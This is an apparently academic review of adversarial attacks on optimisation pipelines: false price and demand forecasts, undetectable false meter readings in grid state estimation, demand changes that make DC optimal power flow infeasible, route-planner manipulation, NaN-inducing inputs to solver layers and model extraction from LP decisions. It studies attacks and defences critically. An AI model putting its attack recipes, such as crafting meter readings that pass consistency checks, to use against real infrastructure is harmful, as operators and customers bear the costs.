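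*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) studied whether a model's resistance to such attacks depends on its training method. The conventional "two-stage" method minimises the squared error of the predicted costs, while decision-focused learning minimises the regret. Since the regret has no useful gradient, each decision-focused method replaces it with a smooth approximation.

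Farhat compared ten decision-focused methods with the two-stage method on three problems. The first is a shortest-path LP on maps from the computer game Warcraft, where a neural network uses a picture of the terrain to predict the cost of crossing each square. The second is choosing investments under a limit on risk. The third is a knapsack problem, which selects the most valuable half-hours of a day in the Irish electricity market without exceeding a capacity.

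The attacks use the fast gradient sign method, with ε set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15. A prediction-focused attack increases the error in the predicted costs, and a decision-focused attack increases the approximate regret. For both, the attacker must know the model's parameters and the true costs, which the model doesn't have, so this attacker is unusually well informed. All the tests are simulations on existing or artificial data.

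In the knapsack problem, the models with the lowest regret before the attack were the most robust to the prediction-focused attack and the least robust to the decision-focused one. The models with the highest initial regret showed the opposite pattern. Many of the knapsack models predicted costs badly but still led to good decisions. This can happen because some errors, such as doubling every predicted cost, leave the best choice unchanged. In the Warcraft and investment problems, where most predictions were accurate, neither attack did much harm. Farhat therefore suggests that a model is robust when it leads to good decisions and its predictions are close to the true costs.

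Results on three problems are little evidence for that hypothesis, and the robustness measures make it harder to assess. Farhat calls a model robust if its results change little, so a model that made poor decisions before the attack can still count as robust if it keeps making them. One measure uses the absolute change in regret, so it also counts an accidental improvement as damage.

The decision-focused attack uses the same approximation the model used in training. A method might look robust because its approximation guides the attack badly, just as XGBoost looked robust to an attack whose gradient estimate was useless. Farhat didn't run the decision-focused attack on the two-stage model, which has no such approximation, although adding noise to the solver's costs would have provided one. The study also doesn't compare the attacks with random changes of the same size.

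Zhang and colleagues later studied faulty training data rather than altered inputs. In one shortest-path experiment, they added random noise to the costs in 20% of the training examples, which raised the average regret from 0.851 to 1.003. Their remedy uses a small set of examples known to be correct. For each of these, it finds the nearest edge of the region of cost vectors that share the predicted solution, and estimates how each training example moves the prediction relative to that edge. It then gives less weight to training examples that push predictions towards wrong decisions. This reduced the regret to 0.944, undoing 39% of the increase. On randomly generated LPs, it undid only about 15%. Because the noise was random, these experiments don't show how well the remedy would work against someone who chose the false costs.

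### A factory that follows false prices

Factories can save money by using more electricity when it is cheap, a practice called demand response. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated an attack on a factory that plans its production this way. A neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. Its inputs are forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power, together with the previous day's prices. An LP then chooses the factory's power use pₜ in each hour to

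minimise P₁p₁ + P₂p₂ + … + P₂₄p₂₄

where Pₜ is the forecast price. The constraints limit the factory's power, how fast it can change and how much product the factory can store. They also fix the day's total production. Kortmann and Cramer trained the network on prices from 2023 and 2024, leaving out November 2024 for the test, and calculated the factory's bill at the true prices.

The attacker knows the network's parameters and can change each of its inputs by up to ε, where an ε of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. The attack takes ten small gradient steps instead of the single large step of the fast gradient sign method. In the untargeted version, the attacker pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The "mirror" attack instead pulls each hour's price towards

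μ − 3(Pₜ − μ)

where μ is the mean forecast price for that day. If the mean is €80, an hour forecast at €100 gets a target of €20 and an hour at €60 gets a target of €140. Expensive hours therefore look cheap, and cheap hours look expensive.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory much more. To see why, suppose a factory must use 2 MWh over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh in each, and the true prices are €60 and €100 per MWh. The best plan uses 1.5 MWh in the first hour and 0.5 in the second, and costs €140. If the attacker adds €50 to both forecast prices, the forecast is badly wrong but the plan stays the same. If the attacker swaps the two prices, the factory reverses its plan and pays €180, which is €20 more than it would pay by using 1 MWh in each hour.

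Kortmann and Cramer explain the difference slightly incorrectly. They observe that the untargeted attack tends to move all the prices up or down together, and point out that scaling an LP's objective doesn't change its solution. But adding the same amount to every price is not scaling, and it leaves the solution unchanged here because the factory's total consumption is fixed, so every plan's cost rises equally. This is exactly true of their main test factory, whose efficiency doesn't vary with its power use.

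The researchers measured how far the attacks moved the LP's solution by counting changes in the optimal basis, the set of variables whose values the constraints determine once the remaining variables are set to zero. Moving to a new vertex always changes the basis. The mirror attack changed the basis more than the untargeted one, and factories with more spare capacity were affected more. With ε at 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed for a factory with 50% spare capacity, but only about 5% for one with 5%. These counts don't measure harm directly, since a different vertex may cost almost the same.

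Kortmann and Cramer consider an attack hard to notice if ε is at most 0.1. They chose this limit by looking at the altered inputs, not by testing a detection program. They also removed obvious signs of tampering, such as solar power at night. Within the limit, factories kept about 90% or more of their savings from demand response. With ε at 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible test factory.

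They also simulated four real types of electrolysis plant. The table gives the savings from demand response in November 2024 and the extra cost of the mirror attack.

| Plant | Savings without attack | Extra cost, ε = 0.1 | Extra cost, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

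At an ε of 0.1, the attack cost each plant between about 4% and 7% of its savings, which is less than 0.6% of its monthly electricity bill. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have paid less by ignoring the forecasts and running at constant power. The hydrogen plant can also switch off completely, which adds whole-number variables to its program, but the researchers found no sign that this made it more vulnerable.

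The mirror attack was less effective in summer, when demand response still saved the main test factory money with ε at 0.5. Kortmann and Cramer suggest that plentiful solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that is hard for the attack to reverse.

These losses are probably not the worst possible. The mirror attack is a heuristic that doesn't account for a particular factory's storage or power limits, and the researchers expect that better-designed attacks could cause larger losses. But a real attacker would rarely know the network's parameters. The study doesn't compare the attack with random changes to the inputs, so we can't tell how much of the loss at an ε of 0.1 comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

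### A battery controller with a false demand forecast

An LP's solution stays the same until the costs cross a threshold, but an optimiser with a quadratic objective can respond to every change in its data. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, attack a controller of this kind. It charges and discharges a battery based on a forecast of electricity demand. With the values they use in their experiments, the battery follows

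xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ + Sₜ

where xₜ is the difference between the battery's charge and half full, uₜ is the controller's action and Sₜ is the demand. The controller minimises the sum of all the squared differences and squared actions. This penalises a battery that is too full or too empty, as well as heavy use that wears it out.

Let d be the list of errors that the attacker adds to the forecast. The controller's actions change in proportion to d. Because the original actions had the lowest possible cost, moving away from them raises the cost by a quadratic amount:

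extra cost = dᵀΨd

The matrix Ψ depends only on the battery's equation and the penalties. If the attacker may choose any d of Euclidean length at most δ, the largest extra cost is δ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Ψ. The attacker achieves it by pointing d along the matching eigenvector. A random change of length δ raises the cost on average by δ² times the mean eigenvalue, so the attacker's advantage over random noise is λ₁ divided by that mean.

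The attacker has to know the controller's equations and penalties, but not the demand or the battery's current charge. The same perturbation is the worst one on any day, so the attacker can prepare it in advance.

Li and colleagues simulated the attack on 120-hour stretches of demand data from American Electric Power, a US utility. The cost rose by an average of 85% with δ at 2, 1,000% at 7 and 8,500% at 20. Increasing δ tenfold thus increased the damage a hundredfold, as the formula predicts. Random noise of the same length did significantly less harm.

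The 8,500% figure refers to a sum of squares, not money, and the formula behind it assumes that the controller commits to all 120 actions at the start. If the forecast is too high by 0.1 in every hour, the controller compensates for demand that never comes, so the battery drifts about 0.1 further from its target each hour and is off by about 12 at the end. The squared differences add up to well over 5,000, although d has a length of only 1.1. A controller that measured the battery's charge every hour and revised its plan would correct much of this drift. Li and colleagues describe their controller as observing the charge at each step, but their cost formula doesn't use those observations.

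Li and colleagues also designed attacks that aim for other kinds of harm. With δ at 20, one increased the controller's largest single action by 53% on average, and another increased the total size of its actions by 12%. (The abstract gives 13% for the real demand data, but in the results that figure is for an artificial series.) These attacks raised the control cost much less than the attack designed to raise it, so an operator who monitored only the cost might miss them. An attacker can target a quantity other than the objective without a hidden variable, because the actions are part of the controller's own program. Li and colleagues say an attack could also leave the controller with no feasible plan, but they don't test this.

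### False meter readings

In research on power systems, attacks on data often go by the name "false data injection". Kortmann and Cramer trace the term to work by Liu, Ning and Reiter on state estimation, in which a grid operator calculates the condition of the whole grid from a limited set of meter readings. In a simple version, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where x is the unknown state of the grid, H describes what each meter measures and e is measurement error. The operator chooses the x that makes the squared differences between z and Hx as small as possible. If large differences remain, at least one reading is probably wrong.

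Suppose two lines carry 30 and 20 MW, one meter measures each line, and a third measures the total of 50 MW. If an attacker raises only the first reading, to 40, the readings no longer agree, since 40 and 20 don't add up to 50. If the attacker also raises the third reading to 60, the readings agree, and the operator concludes that the lines carry 40 and 20 MW. In general, adding Hv to the readings, for any list of numbers v, shifts the estimated state by v without changing the differences between the readings and the values the estimate implies.

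The attacker needs to know H and control the right meters. The change doesn't have to be small, because the operator's check detects only disagreement between meters. The false estimate can then feed into other programs that set each generator's output. According to the research Kortmann and Cramer review, false data can also distort electricity prices, and attacks on solar and wind forecasts can cause high costs and possibly instability when grid programs use those forecasts. Those studies concern the whole grid, while Kortmann and Cramer study one customer.

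### When no feasible plan is left

Grid operators use an LP called DC optimal power flow (DC-OPF) to meet demand at the lowest generating cost. It models the flow of power through the network with simplified, linear equations. Total generation must equal total demand, and no generator or line may exceed its limits. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) look for the smallest change in demand, measured by Euclidean length, that leaves the LP with no feasible plan.

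Consider two towns joined by a line that can carry 40 MW. Town A has a demand of 50 MW and a generator that can produce 100. Town B has a demand of 60 MW and a generator that can produce 30. Let h be the output of B's generator and δ_B the change in B's demand. Two of the constraints are

h ≤ 30 and 60 + δ_B − h ≤ 40

Adding the two constraints eliminates h and leaves 60 + δ_B ≤ 70. If B's demand rises by more than 10 MW, no value of h satisfies both.

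A result called Farkas' lemma says that every infeasible set of linear constraints has a contradiction of this kind. If we write the constraints as Ap + Bδ + c ≤ 0, where p is the list of generator outputs and δ the list of changes in demand, no feasible p exists exactly when there are multipliers μ ≥ 0 with

Aᵀμ = 0 and μᵀ(Bδ + c) > 0

Each multiplier is the number of times its constraint is added to the sum. The first condition makes the generator outputs cancel, and the second makes what remains impossible. The attacker looks for the shortest δ for which such multipliers exist.

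This problem is much harder than the LP itself because μ and δ are both unknown and multiply each other. A solver often finds a successful attack quickly but can't prove that no smaller one exists. On a 14-node grid, Gurobi found the smallest attack but after an hour still couldn't rule out one of almost zero size.

Chevalier and Wheeler obtain the missing proof from the defender's side. They look for a rule that tells the generators how to respond to any change in demand:

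p = p₀ + Gδ

Here p₀ is the starting output and the matrix G sets each generator's response. For a given rule, the distance from the starting point to each limit is easy to calculate, as is the distance to a linear classifier's boundary. The shortest of these distances to a limit is a safe radius, because the rule gives a feasible plan for every smaller change.

In the two-town example, B's generator can run at its full 30 MW while A's generator makes up the rest. The line then carries 30 + δ_B, which reaches its limit when B's demand rises by 10 MW. A's generator produces 80 MW plus the changes in both towns' demand, and reaches 100 MW only if δ has a length of at least 14.1 MW. Every change shorter than 10 MW is therefore safe, and a change just over 10 MW succeeds, so the smallest attack is 10 MW. The grid's operators don't have to follow this rule, which serves only to prove that a feasible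 plan exists.

The researchers applied both searches to seven standard test grids with 5 to 118 nodes. The attacker knows the whole network and can raise or lower demand at every node that has any, with no limit on the change at each node. In six grids, the smallest known attack and the largest known safe radius agreed to within 1%, and the solver found these matching values in under a second. On a 57-node grid, the smallest attack slightly raised or lowered demand at many nodes, much like an attack that slightly changes many pixels in a photograph.

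In the 118-node grid, a gap remained between the smallest known attack, which had a squared length of 0.580, and the best rule, which guaranteed safety only up to 0.409. Chevalier and Wheeler describe the attack as about 30% larger, but 0.580 is 42% larger than 0.409, or 19% larger if we compare lengths. The solver proved that no linear rule can guarantee more than 0.409, so either a smaller attack exists or generators can handle some changes in demand that no linear rule covers. Chevalier and Wheeler prove that the two searches must agree under a geometric condition on the safe changes, but they don't know whether this holds in general. They also expect the method to become too slow for grids with many thousands of nodes.

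Regret can't measure the harm here, because the LP returns no plan whose cost we could compare with that of the best plan. A robust counterpart solves a different problem, because it fixes one plan in advance, whereas these generators may adjust after the change.

### Making a chosen route the shortest

The data for a shortest-path problem include the list of roads as well as their lengths. Suppose an attacker owns a toll tunnel and wants drivers to use it. The tunnel route takes 12 minutes. Two faster routes cross the same bridge. One then follows the high street and takes 10 minutes in total, and the other follows the ring road and takes 11. If the attacker deletes the bridge from the map, both faster routes disappear and a route planner chooses the tunnel.

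A large network may have too many faster routes to list, but the attacker can find the ones that matter as follows:

1. Find the shortest route in the current network. If it is the desired route, with no other route tied with it, stop.
2. Otherwise, add a competing route that is at least as short to a list of routes to block.
3. Find the cheapest set of roads that includes at least one road from every listed route and none from the desired route.
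4. Remove those roads from the original network and return to the first step.

The third step is a set cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. An LP that allows fractional removals gives a lower bound on the cost and can guide an approximate solution. Miller and colleagues' PATHATTACK algorithm uses an approach like this.

An attacker who can only make roads look slower has an easier problem. If dₑ is the time added to road e, the attacker minimises the total added time subject to one constraint for each faster route:

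sum of dₑ over the roads in that route but not in the desired one ≥ the time by which that route is faster

This is an LP and a form of inverse optimisation in which the attacker can only raise costs. In the example, adding 2 minutes to the bridge makes the high street route take as long as the tunnel and the ring road route take longer, so slightly more than 2 minutes is enough to make the tunnel fastest. If the attacker can't alter the data for the bridge, they need to add 2 minutes to the high street and 1 to the ring road.

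The attacker has to know the map and the travel times, but there is no learned model to exploit and no hidden variable. If the changes are false, drivers lose 2 minutes by taking the tunnel instead of the high street.

### Is "adversarial example" the right name?

An adversarial example requires the model's answer to change when the right answer hasn't, so it matters whether the attacker falsifies the data or changes the world. If someone really blocks the bridge, drivers are worse off, but the planner is right to recommend the tunnel because it is now the fastest route.

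The attack on DC-OPF is an adversarial example if the change in demand exists only in the operator's data, because the solver then reports that no feasible plan exists when one does. But Chevalier and Wheeler concede that fluctuations in renewable energy "are not literal attacks". If demand really has changed, the solver's report is correct, and their result measures the grid's safety margin.

The size of the change is harder to judge, because "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for a list of 24 prices. A numerical budget such as Farhat's ε or Li and colleagues' δ makes attacks comparable within one study, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice them. For example, deleting one bridge from a map of 10,000 roads alters very little of the data, but it is a large change for anyone who uses that bridge.

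A more useful standard is whether the altered data pass the checks that the operator runs. The false meter readings meet it, even though one of them is wrong by a third. For the factory, Kortmann and Cramer's limit of 0.1 is an estimate of what a person would overlook. Attacks below it fit the usual definition of an adversarial example but cost the plants less than 1% of their electricity bills. The attacks that wiped out most or all of the savings were five times larger. "Data tampering" is a better name for those, since the researchers say sudden jumps make the altered wind forecasts easy to detect. The label can also change without any change to the optimiser. If the operator in the meter example installs a fourth meter that the attacker can't reach, the same false readings no longer agree with the rest and fail the check.

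## Can the solver itself be attacked?

The attacks on linear programs (LPs) so far feed false data to a solver that computes correctly. An attacker can also attack the computation itself, because solvers round numbers and can fail on ill-conditioned equations, and some programs replace the solver with a neural network that only approximates the answer. A solver's decisions can also reveal the data behind them, which a company may want to keep secret.

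### Solvers inside neural networks

An optimisation layer is a solver built into a neural network, usually as its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input u, such as a photograph, into the data of an optimisation problem, and the solver's solution becomes the network's output. The learned model in the predict-then-optimise examples above predicted only the costs, but here it can also set the constraints.

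*Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) attacks layers whose constraints include a set of equations Ax = b, where the network computes the matrix A from the input. The attacker knows the network's parameters and wants the solver to return NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. A self-driving car that expects an acceleration and receives NaN may behave unpredictably.

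To see how equations can fail, take

x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 2.01

The solution is (1, 1). If an attacker changes 1.01 to 1, the left sides become identical while the right sides still differ, so no solution exists. The coefficient matrix is then singular, which for a square matrix means that one row is a combination of the others. Even if 1.01 stays the same, raising 2.01 to 2.02 moves the solution from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

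The condition number measures this delicacy. Multiplying a vector by A changes its length, and for a square matrix the largest and smallest factors by which this can happen are the largest and smallest singular values, σmax and σmin. The condition number is their ratio:

κ(A) = σmax / σmin

In the example, σmax is about 2.005 and σmin is about 0.005, so κ is about 402. A singular matrix maps some nonzero vector to zero, so its σmin is zero and its condition number is infinite.

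The smallest singular value, σmin, is also the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix, where the size of a change to A is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose B is singular. Then some vector v of length 1 satisfies Bv = 0, so (A − B)v = Av, which has length at least σmin. The change from A to B therefore has size at least σmin. A change of exactly that size is enough, because the attacker can cancel A's effect on the direction it stretches least and leave its effect on the perpendicular directions unchanged.

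In the example, changing 1.01 to 1 makes the matrix singular, and this change has size 0.01. Moving all four coefficients by about 0.0025 in the right directions also makes it singular, with a change of size only 0.005. As with the two long routes, an attacker can make each individual change smaller by changing many entries.

### Why zeroing a row works best

The attacker can't edit A directly and has to find an input for which the network produces a singular matrix. Wong and colleagues tried three searches, all of which follow gradients:

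- One raises the condition number step by step.
- Another computes the nearest singular matrix, by setting the smallest singular value to zero, and looks for an input that produces it.
- The simplest replaces one row of A with zeros (or one column, if A has more rows than columns) and looks for an input that produces the result.

Aiming for the nearest singular matrix hardly ever worked in the experiments, although in theory it should be easiest because it requires the least change to A. The table gives the share of attacks that produced NaN.

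| Task | Zero a row or column | Zero the smallest singular value | Raise the condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, 40 × 50 matrix | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Assignment, 50 × 50 matrix | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The reason is rounding. In the example above, the nearest singular matrix requires shifts of 0.002493…, a number whose decimals never end, so the computer stores a rounded value. The rounded matrix is not quite singular, and the solver still finds an answer. Replacing the first row with zeros is a change about 280 times as large, but a computer can store zeros exactly. Raising the condition number fails because the search tends to stall at a value that is high but not high enough to break the solver.

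In the assignment task, each input is an artificial list of 500 random numbers, which the network has to put into one of 50 bins. In Jigsaw Sudoku, the network receives a picture of a 4 × 4 board with irregular coloured regions, works out the constraints from the regions, and passes them to the solver. Ordinary Sudoku would be unsuitable because its constraints are the same for every puzzle, so the attacker could not influence them through the picture. In speed planning, the network combines a photograph of a traffic sign with the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and the solver chooses an acceleration and a target speed. The attacker can change only the photograph. The Sudoku and speed-planning tests use 30 images each.

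Wong and colleagues distinguish their attack from ordinary adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input produces a wrong label that other software can still use. Their attack leaves that software with no usable output. They find it surprising that such inputs exist at all, whether or not they resemble ordinary ones, so their main tests put no limit on the change except that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. For some of the models, with some tuning by hand, they also found successful images that look like the originals by allowing changes of up to 0.2 or 0.32 per pixel. These are still large changes, comparable to the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for handwritten digits.

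The failure also stems more from the software than from optimisation itself. A singular matrix doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. If the same constraint appears twice, a careful solver can drop one copy, and if two constraints contradict each other, it can report that no feasible plan exists. The library that Wong and colleagues used, qpth, did not always do this. Given inequality constraints that no point could satisfy, it returned an answer without warning, while a solver called through the CVXPY library reported the problem as infeasible. In one version of the speed-planning experiment, 38.6% of the layer's outputs violated the constraints, although the researchers had explicitly required a non-negative speed.

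Those outputs violate the program's own constraints, so we can identify them as errors without a hidden variable or a true cost vector. But they come from a bug in 2021 software that occurred without an attack, and checking each solution against the constraints before using it could catch them.

### Bounding the condition number

Wong and colleagues' proposed defence modifies the matrix before the solver receives it. The designer chooses a limit B on the condition number κ(A). If κ(A) exceeds B, the network raises every singular value below σmax/B to that level, giving a new matrix A′ with condition number B. (The printed algorithm takes the smaller of the two values where it should take the larger, but the text describes the method correctly.) With B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200, none of the attacks produced NaN.

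The solver now works on slightly different equations, and two bounds describe the difference:

‖A′ − A‖₂ ≤ σmax/B and ‖x∗ − x′‖₂ / ‖x′‖₂ ≤ κ(A)/B

Here x∗ solves the original equations and x′ solves the repaired ones. When A is square and nonsingular, the second bound follows from the first. Since Ax∗ = b = A′x′, we have A(x∗ − x′) = (A′ − A)x′, whose length is at most σmax/B times that of x′. For any vector v, the length of Av is at least σmin times that of v, so x∗ − x′ is at most κ(A)/B times as long as x′.

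This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the defence changes the matrix only when κ(A) is greater than B, and the bound on the relative error is then above 100%. In the example with a right side of 2.02, a limit of B = 100 makes the solver return about (0.75, 1.25) instead of (0, 2). As an attacker pushes A towards a singular matrix, κ(A) grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

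The defence therefore ensures an output, but it may be far from the right one. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error estimate to other software, which can then decide whether to trust the solution. That seems necessary, because a plausible but wrong acceleration is harder to notice than NaN. They reject the simpler remedy of a fixed safe action whenever the solver fails, arguing that the safest action for a car depends on the traffic around it.

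The defence can also improve or worsen performance without an attack. In Jigsaw Sudoku, training with a limit of B = 10 raised the share of correctly filled cells from 91% to 96%, perhaps because the gradients were more stable. In the assignment task with a 50 × 50 matrix, the same limit raised the test loss from 4.43 to 11.53, while a limit of 200 lowered it to 3.93.

### Networks that replace the solver

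For many planning problems with yes-or-no decisions, no known method solves every large case quickly. A neural solver is a network trained to produce a good answer, or to predict whether an answer exists, in a fraction of the time. Because it learns from examples, it probably has adversarial examples of the usual kind. But it is hard to prove that its answer to an altered problem is wrong, since that seems to require solving the altered problem first.

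In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoid this for two well-known problems by allowing only changes whose effect on the correct answer they can work out from the original.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a set of alternatives, called literals, and it holds if at least one of them is true. The clauses "a or b" and "not a or c" both hold if a and c are true. An attacker who knows such a solution can add and remove literals, and the problem stays solvable as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. They can remove b from the first clause, for instance, because a is still true. If no solution exists, the attacker can remove literals as long as no clause becomes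 empty, because having fewer alternatives never makes a clause easier to satisfy. They can also add clauses, because an extra clause never creates a solution.

The target was NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a problem has a solution. It recognised 79% of solvable problems with 10 to 40 variables. A single gradient step that changed up to 5% of the literals reduced this to 26%, and a longer attack reduced it to below 20%. Random changes of the same size left it at 74%. An attack that changed only 0.2% of the literals reduced it to under 50%. Attacks on problems without a solution were less effective, though removing literals still caused wrong predictions in 30% of cases.

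The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the attacker adds a city Z next to a known best tour. Write d(P, Q) for the distance between two cities, so that visiting Z on the way from P to Q adds

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

to the trip. If this detour is shorter for P and Q, which are neighbours on the old tour, than for any other pair of cities, then the new best tour is the old one with Z inserted between them. To see why, take any tour of the enlarged set, in which Z comes between some cities R and S. Leaving out Z gives a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best one. The new tour is therefore at least as long as the old best tour plus the detour between R and S, and that detour is smallest for P and Q.

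Suppose four cities form a square with sides of 1 km, so the best tour is 4 km long. A fifth city 100 metres inside the middle of one side adds about 20 metres if the salesman visits it between the two cities on that side, and at least 125 metres if he visits it between any other two. We therefore know that the best tour is now about 4.02 km without solving the problem again.

Geisler and colleagues added five cities to each problem. One network predicted whether a tour below a given length exists, where the length was 2% above or below the true minimum. When such a tour existed, the attack made the prediction wrong in most cases. Another network, ConvTSP, returns a tour. On problems with 20 cities, the attack made its tours more than 2% longer than the shortest possible ones on average, which is about how well a simple rule of thumb does on ordinary problems. But adding five cities to 20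 is not a small change.

Keeping the changes small matters less here than for photographs. An image altered too much may no longer show a panda, but a satisfiability problem remains valid and has a known answer however many literals the attacker changes. The budget measures only how far the problem has moved from the training data. Geisler and colleagues also point out that accuracy and robustness can't conflict in principle, because a perfect solver would answer both the original and altered problems correctly. In practice, extra training on altered problems raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54%, across problems with and without a solution.

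This is good evidence that training a network on a task with exact answers doesn't protect it from attack. It is weaker evidence about optimisation, because the vulnerable component is still a deep network, and NeuroSAT still assigns one of two labels.

*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends such attacks to problems with several objectives, such as finding a delivery route that is both short and cheap. The networks it attacks take a weight for each objective, based on how much that objective matters, and return a solution for those weights. A planner can vary the weights to get a range of compromises. For each choice of weights, the attack changes the problem's data, such as the positions of the cities, in three small gradient steps to make the network's solution worse.

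The usual score for a set of compromises is its hypervolume, roughly the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of the solutions beats on every objective. Liu and colleagues compared each network's hypervolume with that of a conventional method on the same altered problems. In a vehicle-routing task with 100 customers, the hypervolume of a network called EMNH was 4.32% lower than the conventional method's, and in a knapsack task with 100 items, that of a network called PMOCO was 7.09% lower. They also count a fall in hypervolume as a sign that the attack succeeded, but it fell for the conventional methods too. The altered problems may have worse compromises available, so only the gap between the network and the conventional method is evidence of a weakness in the network.

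Even the gap is approximate because, unlike Geisler and colleagues, they don't know the best possible answer to an altered problem. In some later tests, their retrained networks beat the conventional method by up to 2.23%.

That retraining mixes altered problems with ordinary ones and concentrates on the weights for which the network currently does worst. It reduced PMOCO's gap on tours with two objectives and 100 cities from 1.40% to 0.06%. But these tests used problems with clustered cities, not newly attacked ones, so they show that the networks handle unfamiliar data better without showing how well they resist an attacker. Such networks are attractive because they are fast. On those tours, they took about half a minute, while the conventional method took more than three hours.

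### What stays correct in an exact solver

Geisler and colleagues ran two exact satisfiability programs, Glucose and MiniSAT, on altered problems to see whether the problems were hard for them as well. An exact program searches until it has either found a solution or ruled out every possibility, so a misleading pattern in the clauses can misdirect the search and might change how long it takes, but it can't make the program return a wrong answer.

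In most cases the attack made the exact programs faster. On 100 problems with 50 to 100 variables, removing literals from unsolvable problems cut MiniSAT's average time from 0.135 to 0.019 milliseconds. For problems with a solution, its average time rose from 0.098 to 0.138 milliseconds, but the times varied so much between problems that this difference may mean little. Glucose took about as long as before on the problems with a solution. The attack therefore exploits a weakness specific to the network.

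An attacker who designed problems to be slow for the exact solver itself could do much more damage. Every known method takes an impractically long time on some satisfiability problems, and a solver with a deadline may have to stop without an answer. An optimiser with whole-number variables might then return the best plan it has found without proving that no better one exists. The attacker can cause a delay or a mediocre plan, but the solver need not report that plan as optimal.

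Ordinary LPs are less vulnerable to this. Some specially built LPs force common versions of the simplex method, which moves from vertex to vertex, through exponentially many vertices. Interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the feasible region, avoid this problem because their running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the data. Rounding is still a weakness, since an "exact" LP solver is exact only up to a small numerical tolerance, and nearly singular constraints can make even a tiny error matter.

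### Inferring a predictor from its decisions

A company may want to hide the model that predicts an LP's costs. A video service, for example, might return recommendations but not the click rates it predicted for each kind of video. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) shows that an attacker can often recover the model, even though many cost vectors lead to the same decision.

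Suppose the service predicts a click rate of αs for cooking videos and βt for sport, where s and t are two positive numbers in a user's profile, and it has room to recommend one video. Its LP is

maximise αs·w₁ + βt·w₂ subject to w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 and w₁, w₂ ≥ 0

The attacker submits made-up profiles with s = 1 and gradually raises t. If the recommendation switches from cooking to sport at t = 0.4, the two predictions must be equal there, so α = 0.4β. The sizes of α and β remain unknown, but doubling both would not change any decision, so the attacker can already copy the service.

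If the service had room for both videos, the trick would fail, because the service would recommend each video whenever its own predicted click rate was positive, and no profile would reveal how the two rates compare. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the decisions can't identify the predictor when each variable has only its own upper and lower limit. They also give a sufficient condition under which any linear predictor that agrees with every decision must be the true one, up to a positive factor. The condition is that an LP with n variables has n constraints with linearly independent coefficient vectors, and another constraint whose coefficient vector is a combination of all n with nonzero weights. Adding a shared budget to the individual limits usually meets this condition.

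An attacker cannot check every possible profile, so the practical attack alternates between two steps. The attacker uses inverse optimisation to find a predictor under which all the decisions seen so far are optimal, then submits profiles for which the predictor gives a tie or near tie. On these profiles, a small error in the copied predictor is most likely to lead to a different decision.

Elmachtoub and colleagues measure the attacker's error as the angle between the copied and the true predicted cost vectors. In simulations with up to 3,000 queries, 10 profile features and 5 variables, the error fell almost to zero. The attacker knew that the predictor was linear and could submit any numbers as a profile, which a real service might not allow. A linear copy also came close to two nonlinear predictors, but only when the data behind those predictors followed a linear pattern.

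This is an attack on secrecy. The attacker alters nobody's data, and the LP returns the right decision for every profile, so there is no wrong or harmful output, which an adversarial example requires. The attack therefore adds little support to the claim that optimisers have adversarial examples. A stolen copy could help an attacker design false inputs later, much as substitute classifiers helped Papernot and colleagues mislead commercial services, but Elmachtoub and colleagues didn't test that step.

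The two problems do share a cause, which is that an LP's solution jumps at a tie. Elmachtoub and colleagues use this for their defence. When the predicted cost vector lies within an angle ε of the region where a neighbouring vertex is optimal, the service chooses at random between the best vertex and such neighbours. It then repeats that choice whenever the same set of candidates comes up, so an attacker can't average out the randomness by asking again. Since the service departs from the best decision only near a tie, the loss is small. By the predicted costs, the average regret is at most

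L · ε · (average length of the predicted cost vector)

where L is the largest distance between two vertices.

With ε at 0.0015, all the attacks they tried had a larger error after 3,000 queries than without the defence. On a video-recommendation task built from the records of 1,000 real users, stronger versions of the defence also increased the attackers' error, but they increased regret too. The defence worked best against the attack that concentrates on near ties, because those are the cases in which the service gives misleading answers. But all of these attackers assumed the service's answers were accurate. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave open how well the defence would work against someone who knew about it and allowed for it.
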